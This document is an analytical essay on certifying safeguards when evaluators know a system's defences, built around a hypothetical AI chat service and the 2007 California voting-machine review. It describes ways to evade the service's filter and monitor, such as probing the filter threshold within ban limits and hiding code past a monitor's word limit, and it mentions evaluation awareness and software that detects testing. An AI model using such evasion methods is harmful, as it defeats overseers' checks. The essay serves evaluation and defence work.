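# Certifying a system's safety when the evaluator knows its defences

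## What it means for an evaluator to know the defences

A safety or security certificate is a statement by a responsible body that a system met a stated requirement when it was evaluated. Makers of smartcards and other IT products have long sought such certificates, and AI developers now invite outsiders to test their models before release. The evaluator, the person or laboratory doing the testing, often learns a good deal about the system's defences by reading design documents and source code, and may run some tests with protections switched off. Real attackers usually start with less knowledge and access. A result that depends on inside knowledge may therefore not reflect the attacks the system will face in use.

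Suppose a developer runs a public AI chat service, where anyone can open an account and send messages to a language model. The service has three defences, which AI developers more often call "safeguards". An input filter, which is a small AI classifier, scores each message and blocks those that look dangerous. An output monitor checks the model's replies and cuts off any that contain forbidden material. The developer also bans accounts after several flagged messages. The developer wants a certificate that the service resists misuse, for instance by people who want working malicious code, and an outside laboratory has to test whether it does.

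### Developer, laboratory and certification body

The best-developed model for dividing this work is Common Criteria (2022), an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, to which government agencies in twelve countries contributed. Its evaluation manual, *CEM:2022* (2022), sets out four roles. A sponsor requests the evaluation and makes sure the evaluator gets the evidence. The developer builds the product and supplies that evidence, including design information. The evaluator examines and tests the product, then reports to an evaluation authority, which runs the scheme, monitors the evaluator's work and issues the certificate. One organisation may be both sponsor and developer, as in the chat example. Otherwise, a different organisation must fill each role, so that nobody with a stake in the outcome can pressure the people who judge the product.

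The European Union has put a version of this into law. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) sets up a European scheme based on Common Criteria and rules out self-assessment by the developer. A laboratory evaluates the product, and a certification body then reviews the findings and checks that the laboratory's reports agree with the evidence before issuing a certificate. The developer must give both all the information they need, including source code where necessary, under safeguards against unauthorised disclosure. It must also promise that every product it sells under the certificate is strictly identical to the certified one. That promise is hard to keep for a chat service whose filter may change every week. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) has since revised the scheme's definitions and its rules on product series and on keeping certificates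 current.

In product certification, the evaluator normally knows the defences. The exceptions are at the lowest assurance level, where an evaluation may go ahead without the developer, with the sponsor supplying the product and the evidence. At levels that call for design evidence, the Common Criteria require it for the whole product, including parts that another company made. If the chat developer bought its input filter from a supplier, the laboratory would still need the filter's design.

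Outside testers of AI models usually get much less. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes evaluators who can often only query the model, who receive limited and often unverifiable information about it, and who have days rather than weeks to work. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

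Readers of a result need to know which of these situations produced it. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), the newest edition of Common Criteria Part 1, warns that an evaluation is meaningful only in the context of the properties examined and the methods used. "Resisted two weeks of attack" is a very different finding if the testers had the filter's source code than if they had a free account.

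### What the labels black-box, grey-box and white-box blur

Testers usually call an evaluation black-box, grey-box or white-box. In a black-box evaluation, they can send inputs and see outputs. Grey-box adds some inside access or information, and white-box means full inside access or information. Charnock and colleagues define versions of these levels for AI models. Their grey-box level includes the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible next piece of text, and a filter's verdict on each message. At their white-box level, the evaluator can see and change the model's internal states, retrain the model, and test the filters separately from it.

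Saying that an evaluator knows the defences can mean three separate things. The first is design knowledge, which is what the evaluator knows about how the defences work, including their architecture, rules, code, thresholds and known weaknesses. The second is system access, which is what the evaluator can do with the system itself. The third is testing with the defences switched off, which changes the system being tested, whatever the evaluator knows about it. Any of these could apply to the chat laboratory without the others.

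| What the laboratory gets | Design knowledge | System access | Defences | Likely label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary account | None | Inputs and outputs | On | Black-box |
| An ordinary account, plus the filter's rules and thresholds | High | Inputs and outputs | On | Grey-box |
| A special account that bypasses filter, monitor and bans | None | Inputs and outputs | Off | Black-box |
| The code, the model and the filters themselves | High | Full | On or off, as the laboratory chooses | White-box |

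A laboratory that has an ordinary account and the filter's rules can test whether the live service's defences hold against someone who knows those rules. The special account shows what the model would produce if every defence failed, but not whether anyone could make them fail. Yet the term "black-box" applies equally to testing with either account.

The term "black-box access" is ambiguous in current usage. Charnock and colleagues include in it the ability to disable filters and the use of a "helpful-only" model, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. This is consistent with their definition, since the evaluator still sees only inputs and outputs. But most readers of a report marked "black-box" would assume that the testers had the same access as an ordinary user.

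It helps that they put information on its own scale. For safety measures, minimal disclosure is a list of the defences and known vulnerabilities. Substantial disclosure adds thresholds, architecture and measured performance. Comprehensive disclosure adds the data behind the model's refusal training and direct access to the filters. But direct access is a form of system access, and their table of model access also lists it under white-box. An evaluation plan for the chat service would do better to state the three things separately, without colour labels such as white-box.

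The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024), guidance for laboratories and certification bodies working under Common Criteria, distinguishes two kinds of special card used in testing. An open sample lets the evaluator run test software or bypass some defences. A sample with known secrets keeps its defences running, but the evaluator knows or chooses a key or PIN inside it, and so can check at once whether an attack has recovered the right value. Laboratories use open samples to find weak spots quickly, then attack the real card.

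### A design may be known, a key may not

Cryptographers have long held that a designer should assume the enemy knows how the system works. In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs published six principles for military ciphers. Under the second, as given in *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023), the system must not require secrecy, and the enemy must be able to steal it without causing trouble. Under the third, people must be able to remember the keys without notes and change them easily. In the modern reading, security must rest on the choice of key alone, and the designer treats everything else, including the algorithm, as public knowledge. The designer may still keep the design secret, as long as security doesn't depend on that secrecy.

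The American mathematician Claude Shannon based his theory in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) on the assumption that "the enemy knows the system being used", a phrase now known in shortened form as Shannon's maxim. He expected the objection that codebreakers often do not know the system. He replied that the assumption is pessimistic and therefore safe, and that it is realistic in the long run because one must expect the enemy to find the system out.

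Shannon's other reply was that ignorance of the design can count as part of the key. If a codebreaker does not know which of three equally likely types of cipher produced a message, that adds log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, of uncertainty. The key of a simple substitution cipher is one of the 26! ways to rearrange the alphabet, which adds log₂ 26!, or about 88 bits. A hidden design therefore adds very little compared with a good key. Shannon also noted that a system with only one possible key has no secrecy, since anyone who knows the system can reverse it.

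The chat service fits this picture badly. It has some true keys, such as administrators' passwords, and the developer can replace one in minutes if it leaks. But nobody drew the input filter's blind spots at random from a vast set of alternatives, and removing one may mean retraining the filter. If the filter misses requests phrased a certain way, anyone who learns the phrasing can use it until the developer finds and fixes the gap. That is closer to Shannon's one-key system than to a cipher. Petitcolas draws a wider lesson from Kerckhoffs that does apply here: any secret is a potential source of failure, so a system should have few secrets, and they should be easy to replace.

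### An unfair fail and an undeserved pass

Critics of informed evaluation worry that it finds breaks no real attacker could achieve. Suppose the chat laboratory knows that the filter blocks any message scoring above 0.8, and can see the score of each message it sends. It rewords a request for malicious code until the score falls to 0.79. An ordinary user sees only that the service blocked the message, and loses the account after a few more tries. The laboratory has found a real way past the filter, but perhaps not one that an outsider could ever find.

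Smartcards raise the same problem because some disable themselves when they detect an attack, much as the chat service bans accounts. An evaluator with an open sample can search for weak spots without losing cards, while an attacker without one might ruin so many that the attack becomes impractical. The Joint Interpretation Library warns that a laboratory that understates this advantage will reach an unjustified rating and, in the extreme case, may fail a product that should have passed. The Common Criteria call a weakness a residual vulnerability if exploiting it takes more attack potential (a measure of the effort an attack needs) than attackers in the product's environment are likely to have.

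The contrary worry is that an uninformed evaluator will pass a system that fails once its design becomes known. Suppose the chat laboratory has ordinary accounts, one week and no documents. It tries the well-known tricks, the filter catches them, and the service passes. A month later, a former employee mentions online that the output monitor checks only the first two thousand words of a reply. Anyone can now get malicious code past the monitor by asking for a long essay with the code at the end. The service has not changed since the test, but the test result depended partly on the strength of the defences and partly on the secrecy of their design.

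Charnock and colleagues point out that sampling alone cannot efficiently cover the vast space of possible inputs, and that black-box methods have proved unreliable at detecting jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model past its restrictions. Evaluators also have less time than attackers, who can keep going for years. According to the Joint Interpretation Library, even a smartcard evaluator is unlikely to spend more than three months attacking a product. Knowing the design makes up for some of the time evaluators lack, but they still need time to read the documents.

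Charnock and colleagues expect wider access to reduce both false alarms and missed dangers. I think this only seems to contradict the objectors, because the two sides mean different things by a false alarm.

Longer testing, repeated runs and better context help evaluators avoid overestimating what a model can do. Inside access does not directly show whether an outsider could reach the same ability past a filter, a monitor and a ban.

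A developer whose product fails unfairly has every reason to object, and the smartcard procedure allows for this. The laboratory must argue for its rating, the developer may challenge it, and the certification body decides if they cannot agree. None of them has the same incentive to contest an undeserved pass. This difference favours starting with an informed evaluator and then correcting for what real attackers lack, which a laboratory that never saw the design cannot do.

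### Who learns about the defences

"Disclosing the defences" can mean telling the evaluator, the attackers, the public, or the AI system under test, and these have very different consequences.

A developer can tell an evaluator about a design without making it less secret. Under the Joint Interpretation Library's guidance, information and special samples keep their secrecy rating when a developer shares them with recognised laboratories and certification bodies that trust one another. The guidance also distinguishes between handing over a document, after which the developer cannot control its use, and giving access to it under the developer's control. It advises that the most closely held designs should normally stay on the developer's premises. Some leakage is hard to prevent with these controls. For example, Charnock and colleagues mention that evaluators who review several AI companies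 may unintentionally carry tacit knowledge from one to the next.

Attackers can learn about defences without permission by stealing documents, recruiting an insider, or probing the chat service. Every message the service blocks reveals a little about its filter. An evaluation gives attackers another way to learn, because the laboratory's files record which attacks worked.

Publishing a system's defences informs attackers as well as customers and independent researchers who may find and report flaws, and nobody can undo it. Attackers may also know things that the public does not. For example, a criminal group might exploit a gap in the output monitor for months without the developer or its customers knowing about it.

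The AI system itself can also receive information about its defences, a problem with no real counterpart in smartcard testing. A language model's replies depend on the text in front of it and on its training data. A description of the output monitor in either place could change the replies that the monitor is there to catch. Signs that a conversation is a test can have a similar effect, which researchers discuss as evaluation awareness. Apollo Research raised this concern about the low rates of deception it measured in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Charnock and colleagues suggest that full internal reports and transcripts could help evaluators tell genuine good behaviour from memorised answers or awareness of the test. The chat developer can brief the laboratory as fully as it likes, but it should therefore keep the briefing out of the model's instructions and the data for its next round of training.

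## Stating what the certificate claims and against which attacker

The chat developer wants to tell customers that its service resists misuse. No test could confirm or refute that, because almost any service resists some attackers and fails against others. Suppose the developer instead makes the narrower claim that a person with an ordinary account, no inside information and one week will get malicious code out of the service in at most 1% of attempts. The laboratory, which has read the filter's rules, attacks for a week and succeeds in 0.5% of its attempts. Working out whether this result supports the claim takes a few steps.

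### From an informed test to an uninformed attacker

Let S(k, b) be the highest success rate that any attacker with knowledge k and a budget b of time, money and accounts could reach against the service. This maximum covers all possible attacks, including those nobody has thought of yet.

An attacker who learns more about the filter can always ignore the new information and carry on as before. So as long as the defences stay fixed, S cannot fall as k grows. If an informed attacker knows everything an outsider knows, and more besides, then

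S(outsider, b) ≤ S(informed, b).

The same goes for the budget, since an attacker doesn't have to use all of it. A developer who could show that S(informed, one week) is at most 1% would therefore have shown that the same limit holds for every outsider with a week or less, without testing from an outsider's position.

The laboratory cannot observe S, only E, the success rate that its own team achieved. The team is one of the possible attackers, so, leaving luck aside, E is at most S(informed, b). The developer needs an upper bound on S, but E gives only a lower bound. The laboratory could measure an E of 0.5% if the best informed attack worked 0.8% of the time, in which case the outsiders' success rate cannot exceed 0.8% either. It could also measure 0.5% if a cleverer team could have succeeded 20% of the time, and outsiders 5%.

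A pass is therefore evidence only to the extent that we have reason to think the team came close to the best attack. For a claim about outsiders, the team need only have done as well as the best outsider could, and reading the design helps it do so. A team with a week and the documents may match an outsider with a month and no documents, but the inequality does not guarantee this because it compares attackers with equal budgets.

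If the team breaks the system and E is 10%, then S(informed, b) is at least 10%, and a claim of 1% against informed attackers is false however unskilled the team was. But S(outsider, b) could still be anything from zero up. The laboratory that reworded its request while watching the filter's score fall to 0.79 was in this position. Evaluators can try to estimate how much an outsider would be hindered by lacking the team's knowledge, but they can't work that out from the break alone.

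For attackers with the same budget as the team, the four possible results bear on the claim as follows.

| Result | Claim against informed attackers | Claim against outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Informed team passes the system | Supported, so far as the team came close to the best informed attack | Supported, so far as the team did at least as well as the best outsider could |
| Informed team breaks the system | Refuted | Open, until someone shows that the attack works without the extra knowledge |
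| Uninformed team passes the system | Open | Supported, so far as the team came close to the best outsider's attack |
| Uninformed team breaks the system | Refuted | Refuted |

The argument has two exceptions, and both come from the way people respond to disclosure.

One is a defender who reacts to what attackers know. Suppose the chat developer watches former employees' accounts more closely than others. A former employee who knows about the gap in the output monitor can choose not to use it, but cannot avoid the extra scrutiny, and may do worse than a stranger. Likewise, if the developer replaces the filter after learning that its rules have leaked, people who have the old rules face a different system from the one the laboratory tested.

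The other exception is disclosure that deters attackers. Suppose 1,000 people would try to misuse the service and 2% of them, or 20 people, would succeed. The developer then publishes how it traces offenders and reports them to the police. Only 400 people still try, but 3% of them, or 12 people, succeed because they now know more about the defences. S has risen even though the harm has fallen. A laboratory that measures only success rates will miss this, so a developer who wants credit for deterrence needs separate evidence of how many people attack.

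### What 300 failed attacks establish

Evaluators often attach a statistical bound to a pass. Suppose the laboratory launches 300 attacks on the chat service and all of them fail. If each attack independently had a probability p of succeeding, the chance of 300 failures would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This equals 0.05 when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 0.0099. At any higher success rate, all 300 attacks would fail less than 5% of the time, so the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 1%. For n attacks without a success, the bound is approximately 3/n.

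The bound is mathematically sound but easy to misapply, partly because it assumes independent trials. If the laboratory made its 300 attacks by rewording 30 ideas ten times each, and rewordings of one idea tend to fail together, it has closer to 30 independent trials, and the bound rises to about 9.5%.

It also holds only for attacks drawn in the same way as those 300. Suppose the laboratory draws at random from a large pool in which one attack in every thousand uses a phrasing that the filter always misses, and the filter stops all the others. The chance of drawing none of the successful attacks in 300 tries is 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 74%, so the laboratory will probably see no successes and report a bound of 1%. That bound would be correct, since the success rate across the pool is only 0.1%. But an attacker who has heard about the phrasing will use it every time and always succeed. The statistic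 concerns the average attack, while S concerns the best one, so extra draws can reveal S only if the pool contains the best attack and the laboratory draws it.

The certificate should also state whether its 1% limit applies to attempts or to attackers, because these are very different claims. An attacker with a 1% chance of success on each of 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If the service bans the account after five failures and the attacker cannot open another, that chance falls to about 5%. Account bans mainly affect the share of attackers who succeed.

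### Writing the claim down

Developers of AI models can start from a five-step procedure that the UK's AI Security Institute published in February 2025, summarised in its *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. The developer first states what its defences must achieve, which the institute suggests deriving from existing policies. For example, a policy that users may not use the model for cyber attacks becomes a requirement that the defences prevent them from doing so. The rewording matters because the requirement binds the developer rather than the users, and a laboratory can test it. The institute also thinks it valuable to name the threat actors and any assumptions at this point.

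Next, the developer describes the defences it plans to use. The chat service's filter and monitor are what the institute calls system safeguards, which stop people who already have access from getting harmful output. Its account bans are access safeguards, which keep people out. Maintenance safeguards keep the others effective, for example by retraining the filter when a new trick circulates. The developer then gathers evidence that the defences suffice, which may include attacks on all of them together or on single components, and brings in third parties to produce or check some of it. It then plans regular reassessment, because new jailbreaks may invalidate a result that was sound at release. Finally, it decides whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim. The institute sees value in letting outside parties criticise that justification, and in publishing it with redactions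 where necessary.

When the laboratory knows more than the expected attacker, the claim also needs to state the attacker's knowledge and budget. For the chat service, it might read like this:

| Part of the claim | What the developer writes |
|---|---|
| Requirement | The service must prevent users from getting working malicious code for more than one of the 50 tasks in an agreed set |
| Attacker | One person with ordinary programming skills and no contacts inside the company |
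| Knowledge | Everything the developer has published, plus the filter's rules and threshold, but no passwords and no copy of the filter |
| Budget | 40 hours, 20 accounts and $500 |
| Assumptions | Bans take effect within a minute; nobody has stolen the model; the service still runs the filter version that the laboratory tested |

The developer has not published the filter's rules but assumes the attacker knows them, so that the claim will still hold if they leak. The developer also assumes that the model has not been stolen, because the institute's procedure does not cover protection against theft. Someone with their own copy could run it without any of the service's defences.

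Developers should also define the attacker before the evaluation begins. Otherwise, they could wait for the results and then define an attacker just too weak to have carried out the attacks that succeeded. Schneider (2007), in the textbook chapter *Schneider on Security*, warns against the similar mistake of designing the defences first and then describing the threats they happen to resist.

Schneider also points out that designing an attack may take far more effort, or far less, than launching it. In the chat example, someone might need weeks to discover that the monitor stops reading after two thousand words. If they post the discovery online, a stranger can use it in a minute. The table's entries for knowledge and budget are not independent, because an attacker who knows someone else's finished attack needs hardly any budget. The developer should state whether the 40 hours must cover inventing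 the attack or only carrying it out.

The team that tests the claim should be at least as well equipped as the attacker it describes. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), a worked argument that an imaginary AI assistant is safe to release, is concerned with novice attackers and gives its testers means equal to or greater than a novice's. The test produces a curve for each tester showing how much effort it takes to evade the defences. These curves are more useful than a single pass mark, because a reader who doubts the assumed level of effort can look up a different one. Each curve still traces E, though, and the best attack may take less effort. In *Red Team Methodology*, evaluators model each adversary's knowledge, access, resources, motivation and tolerance of risk, then check the team's work against the model. This check matters because a team may have all the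 skills needed to imitate an adversary but not use them in a given test.

### California's voting machines

In 2007, California's Secretary of State, Debra Bowen, hired University of California researchers to examine three electronic voting systems, made by Diebold, Hart InterCivic and Sequoia, that already had federal certification and state approval. Some formed "red teams" that attacked the machines, while others read the source code and documentation. Bishop and Wagner (2007) recall in *Risks of E-voting* that Bowen asked them to recruit the researchers, and that she gave those researchers all the equipment, source code and technical information her office had.

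The draft plan for California's e-voting review, described in Scoop's *CA SoS Debra Bowen Releases 'Top to Bottom Review' Criteria for E-Voting*, would have had the red teams start without knowledge of the source code and perhaps use it in later attempts, so that uninformed and informed results could be compared. The final rules assumed an attacker who knows every detail of the system, including its source code (reproduced in Vigna, Kemmerer and colleagues, *Security Evaluation of the Sequoia Voting System*). The stated reason was that some attackers gather knowledge over a long period, have inside access, or find documents posted online by accident. The teams also made no assumptions about protective procedures that the manufacturers, the state or the counties might have adopted (Bishop, 2007, *Overview of Red Team Reports*).

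Under these conditions, the red teams compromised all three systems. Vigna and colleagues built a doctored cartridge of election data that, when loaded, replaced the software on Sequoia's touchscreen voting machine. They also wrote replacement software that could detect pre-election testing, count correctly during it and change votes later. The machine encrypted its votes with a key stored in its own software. Kerckhoffs had asked for keys that are easy to change, but changing this one meant changing the software and going through certification again. Blaze, Cordero and colleagues (2007), in *Source Code Review of the Sequoia Voting System*, add that the keys were apparently identical in all the hardware Sequoia shipped, and that anyone with temporary access to one machine, in California or elsewhere, could extract them.

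The manufacturers objected that the tests were unrealistic. Hart InterCivic (2007) complained of "unfettered access in a laboratory setting" to documents and source code, and asked for a realistic threat model. Sequoia Voting Systems (2007) compared the review to testing a bank vault after taking away the front door, the guard, the tellers and the alarm.

These complaints conflate two objections, that the testers knew too much and that some of the defences were missing. Sequoia largely conceded the first in the same response, agreeing that a red team should have knowledge of the system to simulate a patient or well-resourced attacker.

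One of the reviewers' two replies about knowledge was that secrets leak. According to Bishop's report, quoted in Millican's (2007) *Numerous media outlets publish misleading attacks on decision to limit electronic voting*, the objection underestimates attackers and "profoundly overestimates the infallibility of organizations and human nature". Bishop told a radio interviewer that people had sold voting machines on eBay. Bowen later mentioned a machine from another company, ES&S, on sale there for about $374, according to the transcript in Rosen's *CA SoS Debra Bowen Conference Call & Transcript*.

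The other reply was that the attacks did not need the secret. Vigna and colleagues report that anyone could carry out all of their attacks without the source code, because the team had extracted the software from the machine itself and analysed it. This reply is stronger because it does not depend on predicting leaks. It moves the result from the second row of the table of inferences towards the fourth, but not all the way, because the team still had machines, manuals and four weeks, and worked closely with the people reading the code. The eBay sales suggest, though, that an outsider could get a machine too. Blaze and colleagues judged that a sophisticated adversary could probably duplicate their findings, and perhaps exceed them, without open access to the code.

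Rubin (2007), in *Debunking the "laboratory" defense*, argued that the laboratory setting didn't matter, because most of the weaknesses were well known and good design would have avoided them. That is a fair criticism of the manufacturers, but it doesn't establish what an outsider could do, since an outsider might still be unable to exploit a badly designed machine.

The objection about missing defences is stronger. The inequality between informed and uninformed attackers holds only for a fixed set of defences, and a voting machine without its guards, cameras and audits is a different system from the one voters use. The reviewers knew this, and they described the conditions an attacker would need without estimating how likely those conditions were. California's 58 counties each had their own procedures, and the teams had about five weeks.

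Sequoia went further and concluded that none of the attacks would succeed in a real election, which nobody had tested either. Its case relied partly on tamper-evident seals, which it said the tested machines lacked, but Vigna and colleagues report that they easily bypassed the seals as Sequoia's own representatives had set them up. The company also relied on voters to check the paper record of their vote. In *Report from Public Hearing on Debra Bowen's 'Top-To-Bottom Review' of Voting Systems*, Levy (2007) notes that a state official asked Sequoia's witness whether he knew that California election officials agreed that a significant number of voters had not looked at the company's paper records when they were first used, in Nevada in 2004. The witness did not know this. The written claim should include such assumptions so that an evaluator can test them.

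The passes these systems received earlier deserve as much suspicion as the breaks. Bishop and Wagner note that federal testing had repeatedly failed to detect the flaws. In 2006, consultants to Alameda County called Sequoia's system "inherently secure", partly because outsiders could not obtain and inspect the operating system of its polling-place equipment. This reasoning assumed that attackers would stay ignorant of the software. Vigna and colleagues later extracted the software from the touchscreen machine and found that its simple memory layout made their attack easier to write.

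The 2007 review could also have produced an undeserved pass. Bishop called its results a "lower bound" because every team member felt short of time, in a passage reproduced by Horning (2007) in *EVoting*. E has the same relation to S. Sequoia's system had over 800,000 lines of source code, and Blaze and colleagues estimated that a trained engineer reads about 100 lines an hour, so reading it all would take about 8,000 hours. Some documents arrived only a week before the deadline, too late for the red teams to use. Schneier, in *More on the California Voting Machine Review*, thought it lucky that the machines were so bad. If they had been better and a manufacturer had stalled for four weeks, the state might have declared that its system had survived vigorous testing.

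On 3 August 2007, Bowen withdrew approval from all three systems and reapproved them with conditions. Counties had to adopt security plans and do more audits. She limited the Diebold and Sequoia touchscreens to early voting and one machine per polling place, with a full manual count of the polling-place machines' paper records. The manufacturers had argued that procedures would make up for the weaknesses, and the new approvals made some of those procedures requirements. Blaze and colleagues had already doubted that any practical and secure procedures were possible for some of Sequoia's components without re-engineering the whole system.

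## Finding out which defences depend on secrecy

The chat developer's written claim assumes an attacker who knows the filter's rules but none of the passwords. The developer needs a reason for drawing the line there, and has to put every other detail of the defences on one side of it or the other. A practical way to do this is to list each fact that outsiders don't yet know and ask four questions about it:

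- Can an attacker guess it?
- Can an attacker learn it by probing the system?
- If it leaks, can the developer replace it, and how fast?
- Can an attacker who learns it pass it on, and will it work for other people too?

The facts on the list should be narrow. "How the filter works" is too broad because it covers the threshold, the training data and the phrasings that the filter misses, and the answer is different for each.

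### A threshold and a key

Suppose the filter's threshold has 1,000 possible settings between 0 and 1. The attacker can work out how the filter will score any message, perhaps because the developer built it from a public model, but doesn't know the threshold. The attacker sends a message that scores 0.5. If the service blocks it, the threshold is below 0.5; otherwise, it is 0.5 or higher. Either result rules out about half of the settings, and the next message halves what remains. Because 2¹⁰ is 1,024, about 10 messages are enough to find the threshold.

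Account bans barely slow this search. Suppose the system bans an account at its fifth blocked message, so the attacker can have up to four messages blocked and keep the account. With n messages, the attacker can then distinguish C(n,0) + C(n,1) + C(n,2) + C(n,3) + C(n,4) settings, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to pick k messages out of n. That comes to 794 settings for 12 messages and 1,093 for 13. The attacker can therefore find the threshold with 13 well-chosen messages without losing an account.

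A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values. A wrong guess rules out only that one value, so an attacker needs about 2¹²⁷ (1.7 × 10³⁸) guesses on average. At a trillion guesses a second, that would take about five billion billion years.

A fact can be easy to discover even if it has many possible values. An attacker could find a threshold with 2¹²⁸ possible settings in 128 probes, because each answer rules out half of the remaining settings. Evaluators should therefore ask how much a wrong guess reveals, as well as whether an attacker can guess the fact.

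An attacker who can't score messages in advance would need more than 10 probes to find the threshold. But the attacker may not need to know it, because any wording that gets through is enough.

### The list for the chat service

| Hidden fact | Guess | Probe | Replace | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The filter's threshold | 1 chance in 1,000 per guess | Yes, in 10 to 13 messages if the attacker can score them | In minutes, but the same probing finds the new value | Yes |
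| A phrasing that the filter misses | Unlikely on any one try | Yes, slowly | In weeks, if the filter needs retraining | Yes, and it works for everyone |
| The monitor stops after 2,000 words | Quite likely | Yes, with some long replies | In days, at a higher running cost | Yes, in one sentence |
| Five flagged messages bring a ban | Easily | Yes, for the price of one account | In minutes | Yes |
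| The clues that link one person's accounts | Partly | Poorly, since a ban doesn't reveal which clue led to it | In weeks | Little to share |
| An administrator's password | No, if it is long and random | No, if each failure reveals nothing more | In minutes | Yes, until the developer changes it |

The evaluation should assume that the attacker knows the threshold, the word limit and the ban rule. Anyone with the 20 accounts specified in the developer's claim could discover them, and changing them would delay an attacker only briefly. The evaluation can treat the password as secret because it is hard to guess or discover by probing, and the developer can replace it quickly.

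The missed phrasing is harder to classify. Outsiders might not find it for months, but insiders can leak it. If 40 employees know about it and each has a 1% chance per year of leaking it, the chance that it stays secret for three years is 0.99¹²⁰, or about 30%, which is too low for a three-year certificate to rely on.

Where the answers are uncertain, the laboratory can tell one tester the fact, withhold it from another of similar skill, and compare their success rates. If knowing the word limit raises the success rate from 1% to 60%, the service relied on the limit staying secret.

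Developers sometimes want to hide a fact for reasons that have little to do with attackers. The law professor Peter Swire distinguishes security from competitive motives for secrecy in a 2006 article, which Cybersecurity Wiki summarises in *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*. The chat developer may legitimately want to stop rivals from copying its filter, but that has no bearing on how well the filter resists misuse. When a developer says a fact must stay secret, the evaluator should ask who it needs to be kept from.

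### When disclosure helps the defence

Many security researchers would distrust giving a system any credit for what it keeps hidden, on the principle of "no security through obscurity". However, a post from CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University, argues that obscurity provides some security because it increases the work an attacker must do. Problems arise, according to the post, when a system's owners try to suppress a known flaw indefinitely.

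Swire began by noting that military officers follow the opposite slogan, "loose lips sink ships". He told the Full Disclosure mailing list, a forum for security researchers, that his paper could be read as asking how far Kerckhoffs's assumption generalises. His 2004 article, summarised in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, weighs two effects of disclosure. It may help attackers by pointing out a vulnerability they would otherwise have missed. It may also help defenders by alerting more of them to the vulnerability and teaching them how to fix it. Rating each effect low or high gives four cases.

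| | Little help to defenders | Much help to defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Little help to attackers | Public domain | Open source |
| Much help to attackers | Military and intelligence | Information sharing |

The monitor's word limit falls under the military case as long as the developer can't afford to check longer replies, because publishing the limit would help attackers and no outsider could fix it. If three other companies have bought the same monitor, the limit becomes a case for information sharing, because those companies need to know about it and it must still be kept from attackers.

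How much disclosure helps attackers depends on what they could have learned anyway. An earlier draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001), gives the example of a pit covered with leaves. The pit may well catch the first trespasser, but it stops working if trespassers can come back, learn where it is and tell their friends. Hiding a defence therefore works best against what Swire calls a first-time attack. Attacks on software are rarely first-time in this sense. Swire cites a US military report of over 10,000 attacks a month on its computers, and a single hacker can post a successful method for the whole world to see.

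A defender can bring back the surprise by filling in old pits and digging new ones at random. Swire explains the strength of cryptographic keys in the same way, since stealing Bob's key doesn't help an attacker with Alice's. He also contrasts the pit with a hidden camera, which an intruder can walk past many times without noticing. The clues that link accounts in the chat example are like the camera, but they will stay hidden only if the developer doesn't explain them in its ban notices.

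In *Re: Security & Obscurity*, Aitel (2004) and Swire disagreed about whether attackers can always run a program as many times as an attack needs. Swire replied that they can't when the program runs on someone else's system. That applies to the chat service, where every probe passes through the developer's machines and the attacker may lose an account. This makes secrets harder to discover than in software that people can run on their own computers, but it does little to protect a fact that an attacker can discover in 13 messages.

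The computer scientist Edward Felten thought Swire's article slightly missed the point of the slogan. He wrote in *Security by Obscurity*, a post on the blog of the Princeton research centre CITP, that everyone keeps secrets and the point is to be careful about which ones to rely on. A defender can use different keys in different times and places, which limits the damage from losing one, and can calculate how much effort it takes to guess a random key, but can do neither with an algorithm. Felten added that the military has fewer options, because it can't protect a troopship with encryption and has to keep the ship's route secret instead.

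The chat developer is in a similar position with its filter. Felten's argument still explains why the password on the list gets full credit and the missed phrasing doesn't, even if both have stayed secret for a year.

In *Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2004), the security specialist Adam Shostack doubted that anyone could fill in Swire's model reliably. He objected that it is hard to estimate how much attackers learn from each attack, and that a defender who guesses too low will make bad decisions. It is also hard to know how well the underground market in flaws works, and so what attackers already know. Swire agreed that it is often hard to estimate how much attackers learn from each attack. The "probe" column of the chat developer's table has the same problem, so the laboratory should do the probing itself where it can afford to, rather than accept the developer's estimate.

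Publishing a fact can help attackers even if some of them could have found it on their own. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015) compared attacks on software flaws revealed through full disclosure with attacks on flaws revealed through limited disclosure. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more of the target population, and it raised the risk of a first attack after the report. If an expert could discover a fact, that is a good reason to test against attackers who know it, but not a sufficient reason to publish it.

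Disclosure may also help defenders less in AI than in ordinary software. *The Offense Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* warns that people debating whether to publish AI research have borrowed their conclusions from the debate about software vulnerabilities, where disclosure often favours defence. The balance depends partly on whether adequate defences are possible. A software company can often fix a faulty line of code and send out a patch, but a developer who retrains a filter to catch one phrasing may find that it now misses another.

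### Anderson's argument that openness helps both sides equally

Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, gave another reason to doubt both slogans in his 2002 paper *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*. He argued that, under some standard assumptions, making flaws easier to find helps attackers and defenders equally, so open and closed systems are about equally secure.

The argument starts from a pattern in large programs with many flaws. After people have tested a program for t hours and fixed what they found, further searching finds flaws at a rate of roughly K/t per hour, where K is a constant. Now suppose that hiding the design from both testers and attackers makes every flaw λ times harder for them to find. In t hours, the testers find only as many flaws as they would in t/λ hours of open testing. They leave more flaws behind, and someone with the design would find these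 at a rate of λK/t. But attackers without the design search λ times more slowly, so they find flaws at a rate of K/t, the same as if the design had been open to everyone.

An informed evaluation breaks this symmetry, because only the laboratory sees the design. Suppose documents make searching ten times faster and K/t is one flaw per 1,000 hours. Anderson's formula then gives the following average times for an attacker to find a flaw.

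| | Attackers lack the design | Attackers have the design |
|---|---|---|
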